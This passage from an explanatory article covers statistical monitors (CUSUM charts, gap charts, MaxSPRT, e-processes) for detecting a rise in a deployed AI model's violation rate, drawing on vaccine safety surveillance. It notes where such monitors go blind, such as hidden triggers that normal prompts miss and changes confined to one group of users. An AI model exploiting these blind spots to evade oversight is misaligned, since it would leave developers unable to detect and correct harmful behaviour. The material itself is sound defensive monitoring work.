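| 300 | 0.41 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 50 | 3.02 | 4.63 |
| 150 | 4.03 | 5.64, alarm |

Without the floor at zero, the score would have fallen to −3.61 over the first 900 clean interactions and ended at only 2.03.

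Unlike a single test, a CUSUM has no fixed false alarm rate, because it runs until it raises an alarm and will eventually raise a false one. Statisticians describe it by its *average run length*, the average number of observations before an alarm. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but real alarms slower:

| Limit | Interactions before a false alarm, on average | Interactions to detect a rise to 5 per 1,000, on average |
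|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12,000 | 640 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| 7 | 770,000 | 1,600 |

Raising the limit is worthwhile because each extra point multiplies the time between false alarms by two or three but delays detection by only about 250 checked interactions. A developer who checks 2,000 interactions a day with a limit of 5 will get a false alarm about every seven weeks and detect a fivefold rise in a little over half a day. If the new version handles a million interactions a day, it will have produced about 2,300 additional violations by then. Checking 20,000 a day with a limit of 7 reduces the delay to two hours, with a false alarm about every five or six weeks.

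Smaller rises are much harder to catch. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a chart that tracks newborns with low Apgar scores, which rate a baby's condition just after birth. Among mothers who had given birth before, the usual rate was 2.9 per 1,000, and the hospital wanted to detect a 50% increase. With the limit the hospital chose, the chart would on average take 1,460 births to detect the increase and raise a false alarm every 3,500 births.

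CUSUM charts assume that violations are independent. With a limit of 5, one user who provokes four violations in quick succession can alone trigger an alarm. Counting each user or conversation at most once prevents this, if the old rate is counted the same way.

Raw flags from an imperfect judge are also a poor input for the chart. With the example judge from earlier, a likelihood ratio based on flags takes about 3,200 interactions, instead of 740, to reach 20, so people should confirm each flag before adding it.

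### Charts of the gap between violations

If a developer plots the number of violations in every 500 interactions, most of the points are zero and the chart is hard to read. A *gap chart* instead plots the number of interactions from each violation to the next. The average gap is 1,000 interactions at the old rate and 200 at the new one, so a rise in the violation rate appears as a run of low points.

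The chance that a gap is at most g interactions long is

1 − (1 − p)^g,

where p is the violation rate. An alarm at any gap of 10 or less has a 1% chance at the old rate and a 4.9% chance at the new one. The chart would raise a false alarm about every 100,000 interactions, like the CUSUM with a limit of 5, but it would take about 4,100 interactions to detect the rise instead of 1,100.

A single gap is weak evidence because even an unchanged model sometimes produces two violations close together. Timing groups of four violations works better. An alarm that sounds when a group takes at most about 1,270 interactions has the same false alarm frequency and detects the rise in 900 to 1,700 interactions on average, depending on where in a group the change falls. Gap charts are easy to draw and explain, so they are good to display beside a CUSUM.

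### The maximised test from vaccine safety

After the contradictory results on the childhood vaccine, the statistician Martin Kulldorff developed a test that doesn't need a chosen size of rise. The *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, uses whichever rate ratio above 1 fits the data best. If the old rate predicts μ violations so far and the developer has found c, the best-fitting ratio is c/μ and the log likelihood ratio is

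(μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ).

The developer chooses in advance how long to monitor, measured by the number of violations expected at the old rate. In the running example, a period with 20 expected violations lasts 20,000 interactions. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact alarm limits. For this period, the limit is 3.29 if the developer requires at least three violations before any alarm. Four violations in the first 1,000 interactions give a score of 2.55, which is too low, but five give 4.05, which triggers an alarm. The chance of a false alarm during the whole period is 5%.

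This test has practically 100% power to detect a fourfold rise and takes about 1,400 interactions on average to raise an alarm. It has 94% power to detect a doubling, which takes about 6,600 interactions on average, but only 49% power to detect a 50% increase.

Requiring a minimum number of violations before an alarm can speed up detection, because ruling out very early alarms allows a lower alarm limit later on. Kulldorff and Silva found that raising the minimum from one violation to six shortened the average time to detect a doubling of the violation rate from 6,960 interactions to 6,570 and raised the power from 92% to 95%. They recommend a minimum of three to six violations.

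*Data Needs for Signal Refinement* (Lieu, 2010) shows how a single case can trigger an alarm when no minimum number of cases is required. In the second week of monitoring the HPV vaccine, one case of appendicitis appeared after 25 vaccinations, when the background rate predicted 0.009 cases. The score was 3.73, just above the alarm limit of 3.68. After 108,184 vaccinations, there had been 19 cases against an expected 16.4, which was not a sign of a real increase.

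MaxSPRT also assumes that the expected number of violations is exactly right. When the monitors had few historical cases to estimate the background rate from, they got another false alarm, for allergic reactions to the HPV vaccine. The alarm disappeared when they switched to a version of the test that allows for uncertainty in that rate.

### E-processes

An *e-process* is a running score that starts at 1 and, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the developer chooses to stop. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that

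chance that the score ever reaches c ≤ 1/c.

If an alarm is raised when the score reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the developer checks the score after every interaction and extends the monitoring or stops early. One such score is the running likelihood ratio for a violation rate of 5 per 1,000 against 1 per 1,000. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The score is the bettor's wealth, and no betting strategy can be expected to make money if the claim is true. The bettor can use earlier results to choose later bets, so the developer doesn't have to specify the new rate.

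To keep this guarantee when the change could come at any time, *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) divides the initial stake among many e-processes with different starting times. If a new one starts each day, the one that starts on day k gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to 1, but an e-process with a smaller share has to grow more before it can trigger an alarm.

Suppose the developer checks 2,000 interactions a day and the rate rises at the start of day 51. The e-process that starts that day has to reach 20 × 51 × 52, or about 53,000, on its own. That takes roughly 2,700 interactions, compared with 1,100 for the CUSUM with a limit of 5. But by then the CUSUM would have had about a 60% chance of raising a false alarm, while the e-process would have at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. A CUSUM therefore suits a team that can investigate an alarm every few weeks,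 while an e-process is better if a false alarm would be disruptive, for example because it triggers an automatic rollback.

### Tests of these monitors on AI systems

Farran compared an e-process with seven standard drift detectors at their default settings, using a small neural network and 10,000 simulated data streams. In the 2,500 observations before the change, the e-process raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams, while four of the seven detectors did so in more than 90%. ADWIN, the best of the seven, clearly outperformed the e-process in this test. It raised a false alarm in only 0.9% of streams and detected an abrupt change after 27 observations on average, compared with 77 for the e-process. When the change began in a small part of the data and spread, ADWIN took 115 observations and the e-process 1,919. However, ADWIN has no guarantee against false alarms on longer streams.

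Li compared the e-process with a Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM, with a limit calibrated on 60 streams without changes. Both kept false alarms under 10%. The e-process detected the switch to a more lenient judge in 97% of streams of chatbot answers and 83% of streams of summaries, compared with only 8% and 40% for the Page–Hinkley detector.

Richter and colleagues gave the same prompts to a baseline model and a changed one, scored the toxicity of both answers and used a small neural network to place the bets. The changed models were versions of three open models with the safety training removed. For the Llama model, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

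Rare violations give this test less evidence per prompt than toxicity scores, which carry some information in every answer. With a yes-or-no label, the score can change only on prompts where exactly one version violates. At rates of 1 and 5 per 1,000, reaching a score of 20 takes about 2,050 prompts per version on average, even with the best possible bets from the beginning. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that normal prompts don't activate.

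The supply of human labels often limits monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a few human labels with many from an AI model. In a test, a small model answered exam-style questions that became harder after step 200, and the method used one human label and 15 AI labels per step. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for human labels alone, and its false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target.

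This method monitors the average error since the start, which makes it slow to react to a late change. If a chatbot has had 100,000 interactions at 1 violation per 1,000 and the rate then jumps to 5 per 1,000, the overall average won't reach 2 per 1,000 for another 33,000 interactions.

Developers have also used the CUSUM on AI systems. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses one to detect when a company's hosted open models get worse after passing an initial check. The detection delay scales with the inverse square of the drop in accuracy, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a CUSUM within a single answer to detect when a model starts making things up. At the same false alarm rate, the CUSUM raised the alarm 4.5 tokens earlier than a simple threshold.

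A monitor that pools all traffic can miss a change confined to one group of users or topics. In one of Li's tests, where quality fell in a single topic, the pooled monitor never detected a mild drop, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of the items, but separate monitors for each topic did. In the running example, a fivefold rise in a tenth of the traffic lifts the overall rate only to 1.4 per 1,000, too little to push up a score tuned to 5 per 1,000. Ten separate monitors, each with its alarm threshold raised from 20 to 200 to keep the total false alarm probability at 5%, would detect the rise after about 1,300 interactions in the affected group, or 13,000 overall.

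### Has the model changed, or have its users?

An alarm shows that the rate in traffic has risen, but the model may not be the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible causes, including changes in prompts, retrieved documents and tools. Rates also vary within a release, as Williams and colleagues found for ChatGPT.

The overall rate can rise even if no group's rate does. In this example, the new version is slightly better than the old one on both kinds of prompt, but risky prompts have become seven times as common:

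| | Share of risky prompts | Violation rate on risky prompts | Violation rate on ordinary prompts | Overall rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 8% | 0.02% | 1.0 |
| After the update | 7% | 7% | 0.018% | 5.1 |

*Standardising* the rate removes the effect of the mix by weighting the new rates with the old traffic shares:

0.01 × 0.07 + 0.99 × 0.00018 = 0.00088, or 0.88 per 1,000.

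The violation rate on the old mix of prompts has fallen by 12%, but users receive five times as many harmful answers as before. The developer may therefore need to act, though undoing the update would make things slightly worse.

A CUSUM can also adjust for the mix as it runs. The *risk-adjusted CUSUM* compares each outcome with the risk expected for that case. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives the formula, which for a fivefold rise in the odds becomes

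score = ln 5 (only for a violation) − ln(1 + 4π),

where π is the old version's risk on that kind of prompt. A clean answer to an ordinary prompt subtracts 0.0008, and a clean answer to a risky prompt subtracts 0.28. If risky prompts become more common but the model stays the same, the additional clean answers to risky prompts outweigh the additional violations. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend this chart for monitoring surgeons, whose patients also differ in risk. When the mix varies a lot, the false alarm rate varies with it. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) recommends adjusting the limit by simulation to keep it constant.

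These adjustments work only if the groups capture what has changed. If users find a new jailbreak, the violation rate on risky prompts goes up even though the model is the same. The developer can check for this by running a fixed sample of old prompts and a sample of recent ones through both versions of the model. If both versions have the same violation rate on the old sample, and both have a higher rate on the recent one, the users' prompts have changed.

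A stronger method is to keep running the old version beside the new one and assign users to each at random. New kinds of users, news events and changes in the judge then affect both versions. Davis describes how much such trends can distort a comparison with the past. An older whooping cough vaccine at first seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier trials. Health plans had been recording more seizures over time, and when the researchers controlled for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

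When a developer runs the old version alongside the new one, the number of interactions they need to check depends on how they split the traffic. If the violation rate rises from 1 to 5 per 1,000, a likelihood ratio based on which version commits each violation takes about 4,100 checked interactions to reach 20 when each version gets half of them. It takes about 13,500 when the old version gets only 10%. Developers can reduce this number by checking a larger share of the old version's interactions.

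### What to do after an alarm

Most alarms may be false. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011), in *Active surveillance for adverse events*, report three years of monitoring five vaccines in a population of 9.2 million. The system raised ten alarms, and only one reflected a real risk. Lieu lists the causes of the other nine:

| Cause of the false alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Chance | 3 |
| Miscoded cases | 2 |
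| Unsuitable comparison group | 1 |
| Too few historical cases | 1 |
| Change over time | 1 |
| Differences in age | 1 |

When an alarm goes off, a developer should first read the cases behind it to check that they are real. For example, five reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, triggered an alarm for a meningitis vaccine when 0.97 were expected. Researchers read the patients' records and could not confirm any of the five cases. In another alarm, one clinic group had miscoded 20 of its 21 cases.

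The next step is to check the judge by looking at the anchor items and having the current judge relabel a sample of older answers. If the labels change, the developer should restart the monitor with a new baseline instead of editing its history. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests assume that data they have already used will not change. The developer should also standardise the rate and check whether the violations come from one topic, one group of users or one tool.

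If the rise remains after these checks, the developer should estimate its size from fresh data. The data that triggered the alarm overstate the rise, as significant results from small tests do. In the hand-worked CUSUM sequence, five violations occurred in 605 interactions, so the estimated rate would be about 8 per 1,000 even if the true rate were 5. In 3,000 fresh interactions, a version with a true rate of 5 per 1,000 would produce about 15 violations, giving a 95% interval of 2.8 to 8.2 per 1,000.

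Whether to roll back before finishing the investigation depends on how bad each violation is. At a million interactions a day, a real rise from 1 to 5 per 1,000 adds 4,000 violations a day. If one alarm in ten is real, as in the vaccine system, and the investigation takes two days, an immediate rollback prevents 800 violations on average. Preventing 800 rude answers probably isn't worth the disruption, but preventing even a few usable weapon instructions or deleted customer files may be. For the most serious rules, the developer can decide in advance to roll back after a single confirmed violation, without waiting for evidence that the rate has changed.

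The old version may lack security fixes or violate other rules more often. A narrower response is sometimes enough. The one real alarm in the vaccine system concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which doubled the risk of seizures compared with two separate injections. US health officials recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children, unless the parents preferred the combined vaccine. Similarly, a developer who finds that an updated model commits violations only when using one tool can switch off that tool and keep the rest of the update.
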